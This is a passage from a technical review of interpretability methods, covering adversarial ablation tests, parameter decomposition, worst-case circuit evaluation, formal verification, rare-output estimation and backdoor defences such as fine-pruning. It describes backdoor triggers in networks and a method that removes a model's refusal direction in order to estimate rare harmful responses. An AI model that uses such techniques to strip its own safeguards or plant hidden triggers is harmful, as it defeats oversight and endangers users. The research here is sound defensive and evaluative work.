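The four neurons act much like an OR gate. Ablating them one at a time would make all four look unimportant, and ablating them in pairs would hardly change that. The collapse occurs on ordinary text and dominates the average once the researcher ablates the right group, so averaging over inputs isn't the problem. Masking more of the top-ranked neurons doesn't help either. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by activation size or gradient instead, masking as many as 1,000 of them in three of the largest models did far less damage than masking the small sets their own method found.

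The search gives an upper limit on the number of neurons needed, because it adds neurons strictly in order of rank. It would miss a smaller group further down the list, and a set of 45 may include neurons that make no difference. The neurons also stayed the same when the researchers changed the input's language or subject, provided the text had more than ten tokens. This suggests a very general role, perhaps a constant signal that later layers need regardless of the text's subject. Mean ablation would help to test this because it preserves constant signals, but the experiments replaced activations with zeros.

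### Ablation in any combination

A stricter definition of an unimportant component would have excluded these neurons. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call a component causally unimportant on an input only to the extent that ablating it leaves the output unchanged. This must hold when any combination of unimportant components is ablated, whether partially or fully.

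Removing all the supposedly unimportant components together is a much weaker test. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two components that cancel each other, one adding 5 to a logit and the other subtracting 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test allows a researcher to discard them, but both are important under the strict definition because removing just one moves the logit by 5. Each component keeps its effect when the other is gone, unlike the erasing neurons described earlier, which respond to the component they counteract and weaken when it disappears.

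| Test | Two components that cancel | Two that back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one at a time | Both important | Both unimportant |
| Ablate all the unimportant ones together | Both may be unimportant | At least one important |
| Ablate the unimportant ones in every combination | Both important | At least one important |

The last column shows a limit of the strict definition. If either of two backups is enough, the network needs only one, so the other counts as unimportant under the definition. The definition prevents a researcher from discarding the whole group, but it doesn't identify every backup.

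Partial ablation can also reveal effects that complete removal misses. For example, an output could depend on a component's strength m through the product m(1 − m), which is 0 both at full strength (m = 1) and after complete removal (m = 0), but 0.25 at half strength.

### From random masks to adversarial masks

The definition covers every combination of ablations, and there are infinitely many. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from the 2025 paper, and its 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), approximate it by training. They also learn the components during training instead of starting from neurons or heads. Both methods use the same five steps.

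1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. A piece consists of two vectors, v and u. It measures how far the incoming activation vector points along v and writes u in proportion. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns.
2. Train a predictor, itself a neural network, to estimate each piece's causal importance g on the current input. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that it can go.
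3. Choose a number r between 0 and 1 for each piece, and multiply the piece by the mask m = g + (1 − g)r.
4. Run the model with these masked pieces and measure how far its output is from the original model's. For language models, the measure is KL divergence.
5. Adjust the pieces and the predictor to reduce this difference, with a penalty on every value of g above 0.

The mask m lies between g and 1, so the method can ablate a piece only as far as its predicted importance g allows. The mask is always 1 when g is 1 and equals r when g is 0. Without the penalty, the predictor could set every g to 1, which would leave the model intact and explain nothing. Further terms keep the sum of the pieces close to the original matrix, and VPD treats any remainder as one more piece whose importance is always 0.

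SPD draws each r uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With enough draws, this would cover every combination. In the 2025 paper, SPD recovered the known mechanisms of the toy models. Christensen and Smith then extended it in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) to a small transformer trained on a copying task and to GPT-2 small, where they found pieces corresponding to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

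In a larger network, random masks are unlikely to produce the worst combination. Suppose 100 unimportant pieces each shift a logit slightly, 50 of them by +0.1 and 50 by −0.1, so that they cancel. Random masks will typically move the logit by about 0.3. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones moves it by 5. Training on random masks does little to prevent this, because the harmful combination almost never comes up.

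VPD therefore searches for harmful masks. It uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the values of r to increase the KL divergence and resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. During training, VPD carries the adversarial values over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per batch, which takes less compute than starting afresh. It also continues to use random masks so that the average case does not suffer. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch and run it for longer, because the values used in training might have become stuck where they no longer do much damage.

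This evaluation takes a maximum over masks and an average over inputs. Its allowed set contains ordinary, non-adversarial text and every mask that g permits. No component exceeds its normal strength.

Averaging over inputs disadvantages rare components less here than in an ordinary ablation score, because g can differ on every input. In the 0.2a + 20b model, setting g to 1 for b on the one input where b is on prevents an error of 20 points on that input, and the penalty for doing so applies only to that input. The benefit and the penalty are equally rare, so b's rarity does not count against it.

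The predictor needs examples to learn from. Each batch in the VPD experiment had 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions, so a piece needed at one position in 10,000 would give the predictor about three examples per batch. A piece needed at one position in a billion would give it about 13 examples in all of training. That piece's average g would also be about 10⁻⁹, far below the 10⁻⁶ that Bushnaq and colleagues require to count a piece as live.

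### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were live at the end. On average, 205 of the live pieces (2.1%) had a g above 0 at any one token position.

Those 205 pieces reproduce the model's behavior only roughly. The original model had a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 on held-out text (the loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so lower is better). The loss was 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 with only the pieces whose g was above 0. The original model had reached those losses after about 27% and 12% of its training compute, respectively. The researchers then used gradient ascent to choose the masks.

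| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. After 160 steps, masks that affect only the supposedly unimportant part of the network therefore make it much worse than uniform guessing. Random masks gave a divergence of 0.24, in a somewhat easier test that masked only some of the matrices at a time, so random ablations alone would have made the decomposition look quite robust.

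Adversarial training still made a large difference. Without it, gradient ascent could find masks that made the model perform worse than random guessing. This failure did not show up in the random-mask loss, and it led Bushnaq and colleagues to develop VPD.

The choice of test also changes which pieces appear to matter for a single prediction. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction. When the set only had to work with every other piece scaled by its g, 14 pieces were enough, but the prediction failed completely once an adversary chose the masks. For the same bracket predicted two tokens earlier, a search that included adversarial masks kept 162 pieces. They describe the set of 14 as a very incomplete account that still identifies some of the main pathways. In a post about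 the project, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write that this experience casts some doubt on the faithfulness of other subnetworks.

One piece in the bracket example may help explain the critical neurons in larger models. Removing nearly all the layer 3 attention output pieces lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. The exception was a single piece that acts like a constant, and removing it essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece sets the typical size of later activations and has no sophisticated role in closing brackets.

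The pieces are not fully reproducible. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece to its nearest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces and 1 for pieces that point in the same direction. A ranking of individual pieces may therefore not carry over to a second run. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition, since many different sets of pieces might satisfy all the requirements equally well.

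*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) later decomposed the weights of larger models (GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B), with an average of 32 active components.

### How much robustness to require

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to defend rejecting a decomposition because of combinations of ablations that nobody would ever try. For every text x in the training data, they invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on x when it is the only piece present. Its importance is 1 on x and 0 on all other texts. They add one leftover piece, always unimportant, so that the pieces sum to the original weights. Removing all the unimportant pieces gives exactly the right output on every training text, and the decomposition is very sparse, with one important piece per input.

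It is nevertheless useless as an explanation, because it is a lookup table of inputs and outputs. It doesn't describe how the network computes the outputs, and it fails on new text. The strict definition excludes it because the pieces interfere with one another. On x, the piece for x must still give the right output when a researcher also leaves in the piece for some other text, and there is no reason why it would. The weaker test is also easy to do well on in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training directly for good performance with each mask set equal to g gave almost perfect scores, which were no evidence that the pieces matched the network's own computation.

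The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without that property, an explanation of bracket closing and an explanation of pronouns could each be correct but contradict each other when combined.

However, Bushnaq and colleagues argue, against their own criterion, that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network can hold more small circuits than it has neurons by letting them overlap. On any input, most of these circuits are idle, but each adds a little interference. Normally the interference largely cancels, like the 100 small contributions of +0.1 and −0.1 above. An adversary can change the output by removing only the interference that pushes one way. Every idle circuit would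 then count as important, so the description of what the network does on an input would include nearly the whole network.

Their remedy is to make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch. Interference differs from text to text, so values that exploit it on one text will usually fail on the others, while a systematic defect will show up on many. Their example is an engineer who removes a model's knowledge of biology by switching off the pieces important for biology texts. That choice is very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text, and if it did, the edit would disrupt the model's output on that text and probably on few others.

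The large divergences in the table were found under this restriction. Each search applied the same values of r to 128 sequences, so interference on a single text cannot explain a divergence of 40. With almost 39,000 adjustable values, the masks may still be overfitted to the batch. Applying them to new text would show how much of the damage is systematic. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the decomposition as less robust than it should be and expect that better training could improve it substantially.

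They are not sure how much robustness is enough, but suggest asking which combinations of pieces someone might realistically ablate, and on which inputs, and requiring robustness for those. For an engineer planning a few edits, failures that appear only after 160 steps of deliberate search may never matter. The current decomposition does not support the stronger claim that nothing outside the 205 pieces can affect the output.

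## Worst-case inputs and proven bounds for circuits

Researchers use adversarial masks to search for the most harmful combination of ablations, but they still average the damage over ordinary text. They can also keep the circuit fixed and search for inputs on which it fails. Suppose a circuit matches the full model exactly on 99 out of 100 sentences. On the last one, the model assigns nearly all its probability to a name to which the circuit assigns only about 1 in 6,800, a KL divergence of 8.83. The mean divergence is then 0.088, the same as for a circuit that is slightly off on every sentence.

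### A million pairs of inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined the tails of three published circuits. Two are circuits in GPT-2 small, for IOI and for the task of completing a range of years with a larger number, which researchers call greater-than. The third comes from a four-layer, attention-only model and handles the docstring task, in which the model has to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

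For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and crossed them to get a million pairs. On each pair, they used the corrupted input to resample-ablate every edge outside the circuit. They scored the pair by the KL divergence between the full model's and the circuit's outputs on the clean input.

Crossing makes the test harsher than the one researchers designed the circuits for. In the original IOI data, for example, the corrupted sentence kept the clean sentence's object and place and changed only the names. So uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also scored a million pairs matched in the original way.

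| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Crossed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Docstring | Crossed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than | Crossed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

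Using the original pairs lowers the mean far more than the maximum. For IOI, the mean falls by a factor of nearly nine and the maximum by a factor of less than two, so the mean is a worse guide to the tail in this gentler test.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the crossed pairs on the ground that nothing in the published account of IOI depends on the object or the place, so replacing either should not matter. That is a fair test of the claim that the circuit explains the model's whole output. It is less fair as a test of how the model chooses between two names, because KL divergence also penalizes a circuit for missing the object's effect on words such as "her".

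The crossed figures also need some caution because some of the listed divergences conflict with the listed logits. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top choice was the same name as the model's, yet the listed divergences are 13.50 and 13.35. The circuit's top choice among 50,257 tokens has a probability of at least 1/50,257, so the divergence cannot be much above 10.8 when the model is nearly certain of that name. The logits listed for these two pairs imply a far smaller divergence. One docstring pair has the same problem. The logits and the divergences may come from different runs. The worst pairs under the original matching show no such conflict, so they are better evidence.

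### Where the circuits fail

Many of the worst IOI sentences involve romantic objects. The dataset has only eight objects, and "kiss" or "necklace" appears in six of the ten worst crossed pairs. The other four involve a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the whole sample by object, the high percentiles varied considerably between objects, and the romantic objects were among the worst, along with some others.

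The pattern also appears under the original matching, where eight of the ten worst sentences mention a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The clean and corrupted sentences share the same object under this matching, so a clash between two objects cannot be the cause. In the worst of the ten, Stephen and Jacob are at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence.

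uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. A search based on average effects would tend to leave such components out. The experiment did not identify any of them, however, and the failures could also come from components that are active on every sentence but matter more on some.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst crossed pairs share the same corrupted input, a function with parameters named "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit often predicts "file" even though the clean input has no parameter with that name. This looks like spoofing, where the ablated edges carry a strong signal from the wrong function. However, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not statistically confirm an explanation for the docstring failures in general.

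The greater-than circuit has milder failures. In all ten of its worst crossed pairs, its top choice matches the model's. Its worst original pair starts from "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", where the model's top three continuations are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, so the circuit does the task but seems to lack the model's preference for round numbers. Whether that is a failure depends on what the circuit is meant to explain.

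### Percentile bounds

The maxima in the table are taken over samples, so a different million pairs could contain a worse one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out what one can establish from a sample about all the inputs the templates generate.

Let p be the percentile of interest, written as a fraction, and let ε be a safety margin. The researcher draws n independent inputs, sorts the divergences from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is a valid upper bound on the true percentile unless k or more of the samples fall below that percentile. Each sample does so with probability p, so

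probability that the bound holds = P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y is binomial with n trials and success probability p.

Their table includes a case with p = 0.95, ε = 0.04 and n = 59. Here (p + ε)n = 0.99 × 59 = 58.41, which rounds up to 59, so the bound is the largest divergence in the sample. It fails only if all 59 samples fall below the 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. The bound therefore holds with just over 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard shortcut for such calculations, would require 937 samples for the same guarantee.

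Higher percentiles and tighter margins require more samples. Bounding the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence takes 1,049 samples, while bounding the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence takes 31,236.

The crossed pairs are not independent, because each clean input appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting the million pairs as 1,000 independent draws. On that basis, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 93% confidence.

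No sample gives a bound of this kind on the maximum. The 59 draws support the claim that at most 5% of inputs are worse than the worst one seen, but they don't limit how much worse those inputs can be. In the 0.2a + 20b model, ablating b would almost certainly have no effect on any of the 59 inputs. The 95th percentile of the effect is indeed zero, but the maximum is 20. Drawing more inputs shrinks the fraction that could be worse, but it doesn't limit the size of the error unless the researcher can test every possible input.

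The guarantee also covers only the distribution that produced the sample. The IOI dataset has eight objects, so the guarantee does not cover sentences with any other object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect worse failures on untested sentences, such as one in which Mary secretly plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

### Agreement by coincidence

A close match on one input can be as misleading as a good average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied this with a score they call unfaithfulness:

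U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|.

Q is the change in an output measure when the clean input replaces the corrupted one, and a perfect circuit has a U of 0. On one verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges had a U of 0.267. When the search added more edges, U rose to about 80. If the first 31 edges had captured the model's computation, adding more of the model should not have made the match so much worse.

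Wu and colleagues explain that a circuit and a model are both functions of the input, and the graphs of two very different functions can cross at a single point. A small circuit may therefore match the model at that point by luck, while a larger circuit may be further from the model there even though it is closer over the whole range of inputs.

Another of their examples shows how little one match can mean. The prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" calls for a plural verb. The full model gave plural verbs 0.353 more probability than singular ones, and a circuit found on this prompt came close, with 0.336. On "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb next but whose corrupted version was "The teachers the parents",

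 the full model preferred the right verb form by 0.120, while the same circuit preferred the wrong form by 0.224. The two prompts have different sentence structures, so this is a demanding test of transfer, but nothing in the first result hinted at the second.

To discount lucky matches, Wu and colleagues define pessimistic unfaithfulness. For a circuit of m edges, it is the largest U found at size m or any larger size:

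Ū(m) = max U(n), over all n from m up to the full model.

For the verb-agreement prompt, the 31-edge circuit's score rises from 0.267 to about 80. This is a maximum over circuit sizes for a fixed input, not a worst case over inputs. Wu and colleagues compute it from only some of the possible sizes, so the true maximum may be higher.

They do not conclude that a U of 80 is a serious failure, because very large scores usually come from dividing by a Q(model) close to zero, as with the enormous percentages that Miller and colleagues found on individual IOI prompts. The undivided gap between circuit and model tends to be larger on prompts where Q(model) is large. They also found that when the model responds more strongly, its most important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only a little more. When the response is weak, the minor edges left out of the circuit therefore account for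 a larger share of it.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* uses KL divergence, so division by a small number cannot explain the failures it reports. A circuit that answers "Jacob" where the model answers "Stephen" really behaves differently from the model.

Wu and colleagues recommend summing Q over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with a weak response count for less. But errors on different prompts can then cancel. If the model's Q is 4 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, and the circuit's is 3.8 and 0.25, both sums are 4.05, so the unfaithfulness is zero.

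### Proofs over a region of inputs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) tests circuits on continuous regions of inputs instead of isolated test points. It calls a circuit input-robust if, when the components outside the circuit are fixed at constant values, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output for every input in a chosen region. The region consists of small balls around selected inputs. For example, the ball around a photograph could contain every image whose pixels differ from the photograph's by no more than a set amount.

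To check this property, they use a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no allowed input produces it. Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, while faithfulness is a relation between two. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a paired network, which they call a siamese encoding:

1. They make a second copy of the network and fix every component outside the circuit at its constant value, so that the copy computes the circuit's output.
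2. They join the copy to the original so that both receive the same input.
3. They ask the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.

Their search removes components one at a time, much as ACDC removes edges, but keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

In the notation for maximal influence, S is the group of components outside the circuit, v is their constant values, and the region determines the allowed set. A proof shows that the maximal influence of S over that set is at most δ. Sampling and adversarial search show only that the true maximum is at least as large as the worst case they find.

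### Proofs over patch values

A circuit can be input-robust when the components outside it are fixed at one set of constants but not at another. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if its output on each selected input stays within δ of the model's for every set of values that the outside components could take on inputs in a region. Zero, mean and resample ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same circuit, and a proof of patching-robustness addresses this problem by covering a whole range of replacement values at once.

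This test uses a slightly modified paired network, in which the circuit's copy receives the selected input x and the original network receives a second input z that can vary over the region. The copy's components outside the circuit take the values they have in the original network on z. All the values in one patch therefore come from the same input, which rules out combinations that the network could never produce.

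Hadad and colleagues tested both properties on small image classifiers for four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft). For comparison, they ran the same search with ordinary tests instead of proofs, then checked how many of the resulting circuits were robust over the region.

| Dataset | Input-robust, search by sampling | Patching-robust, search with zero ablation | Patching-robust, search with mean ablation | Time for a verified search, input / patching |
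|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% | 50 / 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% | 10 / 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 17 / 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 / 3 minutes |

The verified circuits were all robust by construction, because the search rejected any removal that the verifier could not certify. Robustness did not require much larger circuits. The input-robust circuits had 2% to 26% more components than those found by sampling. The patching-robust circuits were about the same size as the rest, and on MNIST they were smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20. The ordinary searches had therefore often kept a poor set of components when a robust set of similar size was available, but they were much faster, usually finishing in well under a second.

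### Larger circuits and blocking sets

On the verb-agreement prompt, adding edges to a circuit made it much less faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the test requires both kinds of robustness and takes its patch values from a region that includes all the inputs being tested. The test must also allow any mixture of the values that different components take on different inputs.

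Roughly, this works because a component outside the circuit must be harmless at every value in the allowed range. Moving it into the circuit restores its ordinary value, which is in that range, so the original proof also covers the larger circuit.

When enlarging a circuit can never make it fail, a search that removes one component at a time also ends with a circuit that contains no removable group. Without this property, the search can miss such a group. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that combines the outputs of three parts, x₂, x₁ and x₁, by exclusive-or (XOR). The two copies of x₁ cancel, leaving x₂. Removing any one part gives the wrong answer, so the search would keep all three, although removing both copies of x₁ together does no harm.

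Another of their algorithms looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Two components that fully back each other up form a blocking set together, though neither does alone. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set. Listing these sets takes much more computation as they get larger, so the experiments only looked for sets of up to three components. A search with that limit would miss a group like the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that cause a collapse only when all four are removed.

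### The limits of verification

The proofs apply only within the chosen regions. A ball around a photograph of a stop sign covers slight changes in its pixels, but not a different sign or a view from another angle. This approach is harder to apply to text because replacing "drink" with "kiss" is a jump from one token vector to another. A ball large enough to include both vectors would also contain many that correspond to no word.

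The other obstacle is model size. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, although they expect the tools to keep improving. None of their experiments used a language model.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that does scale to GPT-2 and standard image models, but it gives a different guarantee. It runs a circuit search on up to 1,000 random subsets of the dataset and certifies which components the search would still select after limited edits to the data. Because it reuses stored results, it needs only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search. The resulting language circuits were up to 80% smaller than the baselines at equal or better accuracy. The guarantee addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured when they resampled their data, but it does not limit how far the circuit's output can be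 from the model's on a particular input.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A third kind of result, between a percentile and a proof, is an estimate of how often a rare event happens. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that can estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes it. The center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, later tested several approaches on small language models.

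The tests in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) used models of one, two and four layers and eight simple distributions of random text, such as strings of English words or Python tokens. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Wu and Hilton established the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, and chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then use about 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

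Two of the methods use importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input:

P(event) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0),

where p is the original distribution. Suppose a model gives a certain output only when the last token is one that appears once in a million inputs. If q makes that token appear half the time, half the samples produce the output, and each of them has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. The average is one in a million, and a handful of samples is enough to find it.

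Wu and Hilton used gradients to construct q in two ways. The simpler method makes each input token more likely in proportion to how much it raises the target's logit on average. It treats each position separately, so it can miss interactions between tokens, as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens are the same. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the target's logit.

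Activation extrapolation estimates an event's probability from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that produce the event. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses it to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest. A second version splits the model's final activation vector into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. The first part from any input can then be combined with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real vectors yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

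| Average loss (0 is perfect) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss depends on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to a single estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. Even the best method is therefore rough, though the true frequencies span a factor of 10,000. Wu and Hilton attribute the random walk's advantage in the largest model to more complex interactions between tokens. The second extrapolation method still performed worse than importance sampling when given more samples, which suggests that its main weakness is the independence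 assumption.

Despite these results, the Alignment Research Center remains more interested in extrapolation. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero, while treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate. Importance sampling also adds little to adversarial training, which already consists of finding bad inputs and training on them. With extrapolation, a model could in principle be trained to lower the estimate directly.

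The tests used random tokens and single-token outputs, which are very different from the behaviors that worry safety researchers. But the definition of an event is broad enough to include a circuit's output diverging from its model's by more than 5, if a researcher pairs the two as Hadad and colleagues do. Researchers could estimate how often this happens, though Wu and Hilton did not try. The estimate would show how often a circuit fails badly, which neither a mean nor a maximum shows.

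### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Later work moved to full responses from chat models. Here the prompt stays the same, and harmful answers are rare because the model picks its words partly at random and only occasionally produces one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to this problem. They use steering to create an unsafe version of the model, sample its responses, and reweight them by how likely the original model was to produce them.

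According to Pernice and Aranguri (2026) in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, that method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Their own method also starts from an unsafe version of the model, here a copy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 4B with the internal direction responsible for refusals removed. They blend the two models' logits at each token, using a weight α that is 0 for the unsafe copy and 1 for the original. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls in a nearly straight line as α rises, so they measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line would predict one harmful response in 10,000 from the original model.

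They tested this on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to separate requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it refused every time. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many responses to separate the two groups equally well. This tests whether the method ranks requests correctly, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately.

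Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the behavior is common. For ordinary harmful requests, an unsafe copy of the model with its refusals removed meets this need. Such a copy would probably not help with a backdoor trigger, a phrase that sets off behavior the model otherwise never shows, because the copy would be just as unlikely to show that behavior without the phrase.

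## Components that ordinary inputs never activate

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has trained into a network. The network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image or a particular phrase in a prompt, which makes it produce the planted output. Backdoored networks are a good test for measures of importance because researchers know the hidden behavior exists. They can remove the components that a measure identifies and check whether the trigger still works. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted output.

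Ablation on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger, can miss a backdoor. Suppose component b in the 0.2a + 20b model is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On a clean dataset, zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace b's 0 with another 0, so all four give b a score of zero. The score stays zero even if we add more clean inputs or take the largest effect instead of the average.

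An analyst can reveal b's 20-point effect by ablating b on a triggered input or setting it to 1 on a clean one. Either intervention would expose the potential influence that channel capacity measures. But someone who has downloaded a suspicious network usually doesn't know the trigger or which of the network's thousands of components to switch on.

### Pruning silent neurons

If a backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean inputs, a defender might remove the backdoor by pruning (permanently ablating) inactive neurons. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this in *Fine-Pruning* on three backdoored networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs, then pruned these neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%.

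They also tried fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data, both alone and after pruning. The combination is called fine-pruning.

| Attack success rate | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 77% | 99% |
| Pruning | 0% | 13% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 44% | 92% |
| Fine-pruning | 0% | 2% | 29% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures are high partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack.

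Liu and colleagues explain why fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a backdoor. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates it, and clean inputs don't activate the backdoor's neurons. Gradient-based importance scores are also zero for a silent neuron's incoming weights. Inactivity can't be the whole explanation, however, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from the face network.

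Inactivity on clean inputs only roughly indicated which neurons carried the backdoor. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer. The first neurons pruned were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect. The next were active only on triggered inputs, and the last were needed for clean inputs. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell when pruning has moved from the unused neurons to the backdoor neurons. The method worked because the network didn't need most of the layer. Liu and colleagues also found that a backdoor can use the same neurons as the network's normal behavior, in which case pruning inactive neurons does not remove it.

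Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured this overlap directly in backdoored image classifiers. They ablated one filter at a time. A filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern anywhere in the image. They recorded how much each ablation raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images, counting the planted answer as correct for the triggered ones. They sorted the filters into four types.

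| Type of filter | Effect of ablation on the clean task | Effect of ablation on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Damage | Little or none |
| Backdoor | Little or none | Damage |
| Hybrid | Damage | Damage |
| Redundant | Little or none | Little or none |

Someone with only clean images can measure only the middle column, where backdoor filters look the same as redundant ones and hybrid filters look the same as clean ones. Li and colleagues found that weight size can partly substitute for the last column. Training usually includes a penalty that shrinks weights the network doesn't need, so a filter with large weights but little effect on clean images is suspicious. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same effect on clean images, but for some backdoors weight size was too weak a signal to use alone.

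### Waking neurons with small perturbations

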